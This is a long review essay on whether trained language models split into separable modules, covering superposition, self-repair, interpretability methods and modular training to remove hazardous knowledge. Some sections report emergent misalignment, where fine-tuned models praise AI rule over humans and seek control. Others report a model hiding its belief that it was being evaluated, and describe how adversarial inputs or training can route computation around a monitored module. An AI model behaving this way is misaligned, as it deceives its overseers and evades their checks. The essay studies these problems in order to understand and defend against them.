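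Freedom to choose the axes can also make a system appear to have useful modules when it has none. In any linear system whose links have the same strength in both directions, some choice of axes removes all the cross-terms. In the two-room case, one such axis is the average temperature of all four cubicles and another is roughly the difference between the rooms. These patterns evolve independently, but no one can wall them off. Dividing the system into rooms is useful because people can heat, measure or close off a room.

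In a neural network, neurons are a better choice of axes than arbitrary directions, because the nonlinear rule acts on each neuron separately and rotating the axes at that point would change what the network computes. The axes matter much less in the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, because the weights that write to the list and read from it could be adjusted to cancel almost any rotation. Researchers who look for modules there have to search for the directions, and with 1,000 dimensions they have 499,500 angles to choose, so a search can find a clean separation by luck. The ablation test is therefore convincing only on tasks and inputs that were not used in the search. *Decodable But Not Detachable* found no neurons devoted to particular subjects, but modules for those subjects could still exist along other axes.

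## The view that trained networks work as integrated wholes

Ablation can find groups of neurons that matter mostly for one ability, but the groups overlap more as they include more neurons. Critics of part-by-part analysis think the parts of a trained network overlap like this throughout. They argue that the many weak links an analyst leaves out have an important effect on the network's behavior, especially in unusual situations. If so, even an accurate list of parts could mislead the analyst about how the network will behave.

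### Critics of near decomposability

Paul Cilliers, who wrote the introduction to a reprint of Simon's 1962 paper, agreed that complex systems have hierarchies and that theorists had been wrong to play them down. But he doubted Simon's assumption that the links cutting across a hierarchy are unimportant, calling it "a little optimistic". These links are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. He suggested that complex systems may be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

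A weak nonlinear link often has a weak effect, so nonlinearity alone doesn't determine whether a network works as an integrated whole. But a weak link can have a large effect when the system is close to a tipping point. Suppose a language model picks whichever of two words has the higher score, and the scores are 5.00 and 5.01. A link that adds 0.02 to the first score reverses the choice, and the model continues writing from a different word. If the scores were 5 and 8, the same link would not change the choice.

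Cilliers wanted to amend Simon's theory, but Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, argues that people who study minds and brains should abandon it. He draws on Richard Levins, who distinguished systems assembled from existing parts from those whose subsystems "have evolved together, and are not even obviously separable". A trained neural network fits the second description better than a watch does. Schierwagen also warns that functions and physical parts need not match one to one, since many parts may share a function and one part may serve several. This is a problem for anyone who wants to trace an ability to a particular list of neurons.

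Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the same objection to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network by finding which neurons and circuits carry out which tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott regard networks as complex systems with countless weak nonlinear connections. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and no explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind could cover everything the model does. An analyst who keeps only the main features loses the unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, and risks often arise in those cases.

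The point about unusual cases is stronger than the point about length. Nobody can keep an encyclopedia in mind either, but people can read it one article at a time, and they can study a nearly decomposable system the same way. Such a reader misses whatever depends on several articles at once. Hendrycks and Hiscott give an example from 2023, when researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have contributed too.

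Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they predict the weather without tracking individual molecules. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can strengthen or weaken to change a model's behaviour. This approach still depends on part of Simon's theory. Temperature is useful to a meteorologist because the molecules in a small volume of air quickly settle into a common state, much as the cubicles in a room do. Top-down analysis likewise needs the parts to affect each other through aggregates, even if they aren't independent in the short run.

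### The residual stream

Researchers call the running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token the residual stream. If xₗ is the list before step l, the step computes some function fₗ of it and adds the result:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

The model reads its prediction from the list after the last step. A contribution stays in the list unless a later step cancels it, so step 150 can directly read what step 3 wrote. A model with 100 layers of two steps each has 19,900 pairs of steps in which the earlier step can directly affect the later one.

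The stream therefore resembles the ventilation duct in the two-room case, but the duct has only one temperature and the stream has thousands of numbers. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds its activity multiplied by one fixed vector, which is a list as long as the stream. In the simplest case, where neuron i writes along the vector wᵢ and a later neuron j reads along the vector rⱼ, the strength of the direct link between them is

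cᵢⱼ = rⱼ · wᵢ

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The result is zero if the vectors are at right angles, so two modules can use the stream without affecting each other. But a large model can have more than a million neurons, while its stream holds only several thousand numbers per token, and no more than that many vectors can all be at right angles to each other.

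In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes analysis easier, because an analyst who has understood a vector in one layer can recognise it in others. It also means that most later layers can read a stray contribution from an early one.

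Most transformers also rescale the whole list to a standard magnitude before each step reads it, so a component that writes a very large vector shrinks every other contribution relative to its own. This happens whatever the angle between the vectors, so modules that write and read in different directions are still coupled through the list's magnitude.

### Superposition and interference

Superposition is one way a network could store more features than it has dimensions. Suppose it has to store three features in two dimensions. It can point them 120 degrees apart, so that each has a dot product of −0.5 with each of the others. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, a neuron that reads the first direction gets 1 and neurons that read the others get −0.5. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the error. But if the first two features are both active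 with strength 1, the reading for each is 1 − 0.5, half of what it should be. The arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active at the same time. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks that arranged their features in such patterns when the features were rarely active.

With more dimensions, each pair of features interferes less. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 when d is 4,096. If k other features are active with strength 1, and the signs of their dot products are random, the interference on one reading is typically about

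√(k/d)

The interference is 0.1 times as large as the signal with 40 other active features, 0.3 times with 400, and equal to it with 4,000. Every pair of features is weakly coupled in all three cases, so an analyst who measured one pair at a time would not notice the difference.

Superposition therefore breaks two conditions of Simon's theory. The small entries outside the blocks can add up to a large total, and the coupling changes with the input, because a text that touches on many subjects activates more features than a simple one. The network's nonlinear rules can filter out some interference if it stays below a threshold, as in the example with three features, but interference from an unusual combination of features may exceed that threshold.

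### Self-repair

Ablating one part of a network often changes how other parts behave, though researchers would like those parts to carry on as before. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind switched off single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later layer could make up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found that switching off a layer usually affected only a small number of later layers, and they described the layers as relatively loosely coupled. Rushing and Nanda (2024) then found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

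Rescaling the residual stream produces part of this compensation automatically, without any backup component. Suppose the list has length 10 and one component contributes a vector of length 2 at right angles to everything else. That component adds 1 point to the right answer's score, and the rest adds 10. Removing the component shortens the list to √(100 − 4), or about 9.8, and rescaling it to the standard length enlarges every remaining contribution by about 2 percent. The score falls from 11 to 10.2 instead of 10, so rescaling undoes a fifth of the damage. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could make up for as much as 30 percent of a head's direct effect, and that small sets of neurons made up for more.

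Self-repair can make important parts look unimportant. If two components can each supply the right answer, the network loses it only when both are removed, so an analyst who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair among 2,000 components would take about two million ablations, and would still miss some components because some backups will have backups of their own. Small losses after an ablation, including the small losses between domains that Han and colleagues measured, are therefore weaker evidence of independence than they seem.

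Work from 2026 suggests that redundancy is common but can still be interpreted. Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still read how the model recalls it. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep their overall behaviour even after researchers remove entire layers, and they conclude that the organisation between components matters more than the components themselves. But a company can also survive closing a department because another does similar work, and such a company could still be nearly decomposable. Whether a network is nearly decomposable depends on how much later layers respond to. If they react only to a summary, such as the length of the list or how strongly the answer is already present, the coupling runs through an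 aggregate variable. The parts are more tightly coupled if later layers react to the details of what is missing.

### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence for integration comes from fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On eight questions they had selected that were unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example by praising the idea that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave almost no misaligned answers.

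*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls, training on secure code and training on insecure code that the user had requested for harmless educational purposes. Neither had this effect. In the educational control, the model learned to write the same kind of code, and only the apparent reason for it differed. The broad change must therefore have come from what the examples implied about the assistant, not from programming practice alone.

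This result is compatible with the finding that coding and social reasoning use largely separate neurons, because the two findings concern different timescales. Han and colleagues measured how parts of a finished network contribute to single answers, while Betley and colleagues changed the weights over many training steps. A network's abilities can be fairly separate while it answers a question and still be strongly coupled during training.

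A very small change to the weights is enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning, down to a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter leaves the original weight matrix W of a layer as it is and adds the product of two vectors, u and v:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

For an input x, the adapter computes one number, v · x, and adds that multiple of a fixed direction, u, to the layer's output. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. If an influence can spread through an adapter this limited, a single number might be enough to describe it.

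### Whether a persona is an aggregate variable

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a number in 2025. They compared the active features in models before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to personas, or types of character. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models made such answers rarer. *Follow the Gradient* also cites work in which models fine-tuned on different narrow tasks converged on a shared direction for general misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a broad change is more stable and fits the training examples better than a change confined to one task.

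Simon's second proposition allows modules to depend on each other through aggregates. Emergent misalignment is therefore compatible with near decomposability if the coding examples affect a model's other abilities only through its position along one persona direction. This requires that one number, or a few, be enough to predict the change in those abilities, and that the abilities be nearly independent of each other when those numbers are held fixed.

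One number is probably too few to summarise a model's misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. Its benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. Two or three directions that accounted for all eight kinds would still be a useful summary, but there would be no aggregate if every training set needed its own direction.

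There is less evidence about what happens when the numbers stay fixed. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in 2025. They added a persona direction during fine-tuning, so that training would be less likely to strengthen it, and then removed the addition. The models' character drifted much less, and they kept most of their general ability. This result would be expected if much of the coupling runs through the persona, but it doesn't exclude other routes.

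*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival account, in which fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment and doesn't need to strengthen anything like a bad character. The paper compares three versions of a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and the misaligned version. The control with secure code counts against the simplest form of this account, in which any further training erodes alignment, but not against the idea that harmful examples do. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training, which suggests that most of what the model needs to misbehave was present before fine-tuning.

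Whether training adds a bad character or removes a good one matters little for coupling, since many abilities would share either one. In this respect the persona direction is more like the temperature of the duct than the average temperature of a room. An analyst who monitors the direction may be able to treat the abilities as nearly independent, but one who studies only the coding neurons can't tell whether fine-tuning them is safe.

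### Better descriptions of the parts

Superposition need not make analysis by parts impossible. A common reply is that the real parts interact weakly and only look entangled along the wrong axes, as in the example with the axes turned by 45 degrees. Superposition requires a bigger change than turning the axes back, because there are more features than dimensions. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to write each list of activity x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

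x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here the d's are the features, and all but a few of the a's are zero for any one input. Near decomposability would hold again if the features interacted only weakly, but a dictionary can be sparse even if its features interact strongly.

Early dictionaries also left out much of what the model used. Bushnaq (2024) observed in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best available dictionaries into a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. By the end of that year, the company's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving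 specific problems directly, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

Circuit tracing goes further and tries to describe how features affect each other. It replaces a network's neurons with features that read the stream in one layer and write to all the later ones, then graphs the links between them for a particular prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied this to GPT-2 Small, using 589,824 features, and the replacement reached a token accuracy of 59 percent. The tests used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model has to continue with a later year. Earlier research had identified neurons that promote years after the given one and suppress years before it. The new features were easy to interpret, and many responded to large numbers, but unlike the neurons' effects, theirs often didn't depend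 on the given year. One feature could promote 62 even when the war began in a year ending in 90. The researchers suggest that this may be because they measured each feature's effect in isolation, whereas in the full model all the features interact.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same difficulty. Two features both responded to the word "green" and promoted words related to green. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned numerical colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when they asked for the code for green. Only the features' connections to later features revealed that they had different roles.

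The researchers then made ten groups of similar-looking features and had another model guess which one in each group would change a given answer. On their scale, a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The guesses scored 0.457 when the model saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features each one was connected to. These experiments are small and preliminary, but they support the view that a part's role depends on its place in the whole. They also suggest that an analyst can learn some of that role from a short list of connections.

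In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons had been good units of analysis all along. Cammarata, who helped collect the early evidence for superposition, now thinks that he and others misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he describes preliminary checks of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units and estimated that roughly 90 percent of these units have one main job. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' effects on the output and found that they add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron, for instance, responds to unrelated inputs about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

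Cammarata's colleagues at the research company Goodfire tested how many neurons a model needs at once (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the specialised blocks of another Qwen model, and the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A judge that saw only the description could tell passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

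In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports measurements of 23 models, each allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 parts per token is too long for a person to read, even if every part has a clear description.

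These studies have weakened the claim that neurons are unreadable, but a part that is easy to describe can still interact strongly with others. Office workers, for example, may all have clear job titles and still be unable to work without each other. Finding out how strongly groups of neurons interact therefore requires disturbing one group and measuring the change in the others.

Parameter decomposition comes closer to such a test because it divides the weights instead of the activity. A method that Bushnaq and two colleagues published in 2025 splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices. It looks for matrices such that, for any one input, randomly switching off the unneeded ones leaves the output almost unchanged. Independence under ablation is therefore part of the search criterion. In the original experiments, the method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks.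 Those results show that it can work when weakly linked parts exist, but not that large language models contain such parts.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is working better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

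*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into a written description, a second copy tries to reconstruct the list from the description, and the two are trained together. Researchers used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed that it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. The description serves as an aggregate variable that summarizes thousands of numbers in a short text, and nobody has to identify the modules first.

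The change of plan is only indirect evidence against near decomposability, because Lindsey also cites urgency. Models now solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic has had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems. These would be good reasons to prefer quick methods even if a full decomposition were possible. Still, the team had pursued decomposition for years, and its decision suggests it doesn't expect a complete account soon enough to help with these problems.

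### What many weak links add up to

Even a good decomposition leaves something out, and how much the remainder matters depends on whether its parts cancel. Suppose a module explains 90 percent of an effect, such as the gap between the scores of a right answer and a wrong one, and 1,000 links outside the module carry 0.01 percent each. If they all push in the same direction, they add up to 10 percent. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3 percent.

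Between these extremes, the total depends on the average correlation between the links. For n links of size s with an average correlation of ρ and no overall bias in either direction, the typical total is

s√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Average correlation between two links | Typical total of 1,000 links |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice in any one pair, but it more than triples the total. Whether this changes the model's behaviour depends on how far the right answer leads. If it leads by 20 percent of the effect, even aligned links can't reverse the outcome. If it leads by 5 percent, aligned links will reverse the outcome, but random links almost never will.

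Links could become aligned if they all respond to the same property of the input. A change of language, a fictional setting or an instruction to play a character may shift thousands of small contributions together. An attacker can also align them on purpose. Trying a million random inputs and keeping the best would give a total of only about 1.5 percent in this example, because the largest of a million random draws is nearly five times the typical size. But an attacker who has the weights can calculate the direction of each link's effect and adjust the input accordingly. The total could then reach the full 10 percent if the attacker can control the links separately, which real inputs may allow only in part.

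Training exerts the same kind of pressure without an attacker, because it will adjust thousands of weak links together if this reduces the error even slightly. For example, if developers train a model to keep activity low in a monitored module, the quickest way to do so may be to shift some of the module's computation to links outside it.

The remainder may be harder to judge in larger models. By the figures in inneratom-ai, researchers could switch off about a million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model on a typical token with little effect. If a million equal links added up to 10 percent when aligned, their total with random signs would typically be only 0.01 percent. For a given aligned total, a larger number of links cancels more fully on ordinary text, so an average over ordinary text reveals less about the worst case. To find out whether they can safely ignore the remainder, researchers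 should therefore repeat the ablation on hostile prompts and on fine-tuned copies of the model, where the signs are least likely to be random.

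## The view that separation has to be trained in

People who hold a third view accept much of what the critics say about existing networks but attribute it to how developers train them. Ordinary training improves a network's predictions and does little or nothing to discourage links between its parts. They expect the resulting parts to overlap too much for anyone to use or remove one alone, and think a different objective or architecture could prevent this. They disagree with the critics about whether a network needs its parts to be integrated. If it does, separating them will always reduce performance, perhaps more in larger models, but if integration is an accident of training, developers could avoid most of it with little loss of performance.

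Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote that modularity usually adds overhead to a design. Designers have to choose the number of modules, their sizes and the connections between them. They also have to divide the problem into parts, which is hard because people tend to use neural networks for problems they understand poorly. More recent methods let training find the division, or separate only a few kinds of knowledge that people can label.

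### Experts and document pools

In a standard transformer layer, one large block of neurons works on each token's list of numbers. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller blocks instead, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. This saves computing power, because the model can have a great many weights and use only a small part of them at a time. For a token with list x, the router gives each expert i a probability pᵢ, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities. Their combined output is

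y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum covers the k selected experts.

The experts in ordinary mixture-of-experts models rarely correspond to subjects, although they look like ready-made modules. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by which experts processed them and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A biology article contains all of these, so it needs most of the experts. Standard training also penalises uneven use of the experts. Developers usually compute this penalty over a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of one document towards different experts.

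EMO, the model that Wang and colleagues built, has to process each document with a limited pool of experts. The router averages its probabilities over the document's T tokens, and the d experts with the highest averages form the pool D:

D = Top-d((1/T) Σₜ pₜ)

Here pₜ is the list of probabilities for token t. The router must then choose each token's k experts from D. Suppose a model has four experts, a document has two tokens, and the pool holds two experts. The router's probabilities are (0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05) for the first token and (0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.10) for the second. The averages are 0.30, 0.35, 0.275 and 0.075, so the pool consists of experts 1 and 2. The second token would have used expert 3, but its most probable expert in the pool is expert 2. Since most documents keep to one subject, the model predicts better if texts on the same subject share a pool, and nobody has to label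 the subjects.

Two further changes made this work. The researchers computed the penalty for uneven use over many documents at once, so that different documents could use different experts. They also drew the pool size at random for each document, so that the finished model would work with expert subsets of many sizes. EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token, and 128 experts in each layer. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, and a standard mixture-of-experts model on the same data for comparison.

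They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history, and tested the model on exam questions in that subject. With 25 percent of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5 percent, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. Both full models score about 42 on MMLU, one of the two exams, and guessing would score 25, so a loss of 15 points leaves a score close to guessing. The standard model still did poorly when the experts were chosen by a more elaborate method. Han and colleagues did find specialised neurons in ordinary models, but it is easier to damage an ability by ablating a few neurons than to run that ability on one module alone.

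The full EMO model scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five measures. It scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU, but 0.8 lower on a harder version of that exam, 0.8 lower on nine other multiple-choice tests, 1.8 lower on five tests with written answers and 1.9 lower on school mathematics. Wang and colleagues describe this as matching the standard model. But a shorter training run, with 130 billion tokens, also gave one small gain and four small losses in the same pattern, so the losses are probably real.

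EMO's separation is also incomplete. One expert in each layer is always active, and every subject uses the same attention layers and residual stream. The test shows that a subject's experts can work without the others, but not that deleting those experts removes knowledge of the subject, which containment would require. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts for risky subjects as a future use.

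In another experiment, they took the standard model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and applied the pool rule only during a final 50 billion tokens of training. The table gives MMLU scores for both versions.

| Experts kept per layer | Pool rule from the start | Pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

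With 32 experts, the model trained with the rule only late in training lost 3.5 points, compared with about 10 for a standard model. Applying the rule for less than 5 percent of training therefore removed more than half of the drop and hardly changed the full model's score. This is good evidence that much of the standard model's integration was accidental, because removing integration that the model depended on would have taken more training or lowered the full model's score.

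### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed separation at the level of individual weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

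They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed the rest of the network at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task.

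One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head passes the result to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 links to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. A small circuit is therefore not necessarily isolated, because it could affect other tasks, or be affected by them, through the other 32 links.

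Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, so dense networks may run similar algorithms through messier connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and explained a substantial fraction of the surviving ones, far more than in dense models.

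Sparse models are clearer, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of the same ability. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. Some of the extra computing power is needed for reasons other than the loss of integration. Computer chips handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently, and the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Making a model larger while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the researchers haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable.

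### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Someone who wants to contain one kind of knowledge, such as how to make a dangerous virus, doesn't need the whole network to be modular. It is enough if that knowledge sits in weights that developers can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to arrange this during training. For each example, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this calculation by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest version, a weight w with gradient g changes by

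w ← w − ηmg

where η sets the size of the step and m is 1 or 0. If m is 1 only for a designated group of weights whenever the text is about biology, biology texts can change only that group.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used this version on a 254-million-parameter model. They trained it on the English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7 percent of the text, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They switched the reserved part off on some of the non-biology articles so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by 5 to 6 percent.

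To test whether the knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology texts as well as an ordinary model did. This took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, about two-thirds as much biology as the original training data contained. A model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps. A third model had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's activity on unwanted topics. It needed only 50 steps and 13 million tokens, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge.

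Labels are never perfect, and an unlabelled biology text can change any weight. The researchers measured how much unwanted knowledge leaked outside the reserved weights this way, using models that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. For the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. This is probably because the reserved weights already handled Spanish, so the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed them too. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

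In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several removable modules around an always-active core. Their main model, with 800 million parameters, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so one training run gives 16 combinations of modules. They scored each combination by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its predictions. In a smaller test on children's stories, the score was 0.95 for topics they kept and 0.77 for topics they removed, rising to 0.86 after fine-tuning on the removed topics. Models never trained on those topics scored 0.78 before fine-tuning and 0.87 after. The scores for removed topics are high because all the stories share a simple language.

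### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods need a new model, whereas Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, started with finished mixture-of-experts models of 26 to 35 billion parameters. In each layer, they copied the eight experts used most for hazardous texts relative to general texts. They then trained the models further, updating only the copies on hazardous texts and running general texts without them. Finally, they deleted the copies and applied a light round of RMU to remove any remaining hazardous knowledge.

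The table shows scores for one model, Qwen3.5, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Guessing scores 25, so the last column gives the model's remaining lead over guessing as a share of its original lead.

| State of the model | Score | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 100% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 65% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 13% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 65% |
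| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then deleted | 42.8 | 31% |
| RMU only | 44.1 | 33% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.3 | 92% |

Deletion alone left about two-thirds of the knowledge in the model. RMU appeared to remove most of what remained, but fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level after deletion. The fine-tuning data were general instructions with no life-science content, so the recovered knowledge must have come from weights that stayed in the model. For this model, therefore, only the knowledge removed by deleting experts stayed removed after fine-tuning.

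The score of 42.8 depends on the developer fine-tuning the model with the new experts attached, so that they take up most of the hazardous learning, and then deleting them before release. People who download the released model don't have those experts, so their own fine-tuning is closer to the less favourable case, in which biology scores ended between 56 and 65 in all three models. Cybersecurity scores in that case ended near 36, compared with original scores of between 51 and 59, so how well removal lasts also depends on the subject.

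Separation may not always require special training. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) selects the 1 percent of a finished model's parameters most involved in an unwanted capability and edits only those. These edits delayed relearning under the fine-tuning attack tested, which suggests that ordinary training localises some knowledge. However, delaying relearning under one attack is a much weaker result than removing the capability.

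### What sharing buys

The most direct evidence on whether networks need integration comes from Roland and colleagues' experiments on the children's stories. They varied the probability that a text on a module's topic updates the shared core as well as the module, which it always updates. At 0 the core learns nothing from those texts, and at 1 it learns from all of them.

| Score | Core never updated | Core always updated |
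|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics kept | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics removed | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Topics removed, after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

Sharing improved every kind of prediction, including predictions about the topics that were supposed to have been removed. Integration therefore happens partly because knowledge of one topic helps with others. But the benefit was moderate, and intermediate settings kept most of it.

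Leaving out the shared core reduces performance far more. DEMix, an older design with a separate expert of equal size for each domain and no larger shared one, scored only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. Each expert had to learn basic language separately, often from very little text. EMO's always-active expert serves a similar purpose to the core, and both are shared components, like consumption in Simon's economy. The drawback for containment is that deleting a module does not remove what the core has learned.

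Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge of related subjects. In the models that Jin and colleagues cut, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 percent of the questions in MMLU but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the loss in performance. A developer who removes dangerous biology this way also loses some harmless biology, but keeping all the harmless biology in the core may leave some dangerous biology there too.

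### Scale, further training and combined tasks

So far, separation has held up as models grow. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between kept and removed knowledge widened with size. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. Their relearning test also became weaker as models grew, because it always used about 0.5 million tokens. That was 1.3 percent of a module's training text at 800 million parameters, but only about 0.2 percent at 5 billion. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to the further training of finished models, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, still far fewer than the trillions in the largest mixture-of-experts models.

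Further training is a more serious problem, as the Qwen3.5 results show. Roland and colleagues don't know whether training a text predictor to be an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules.

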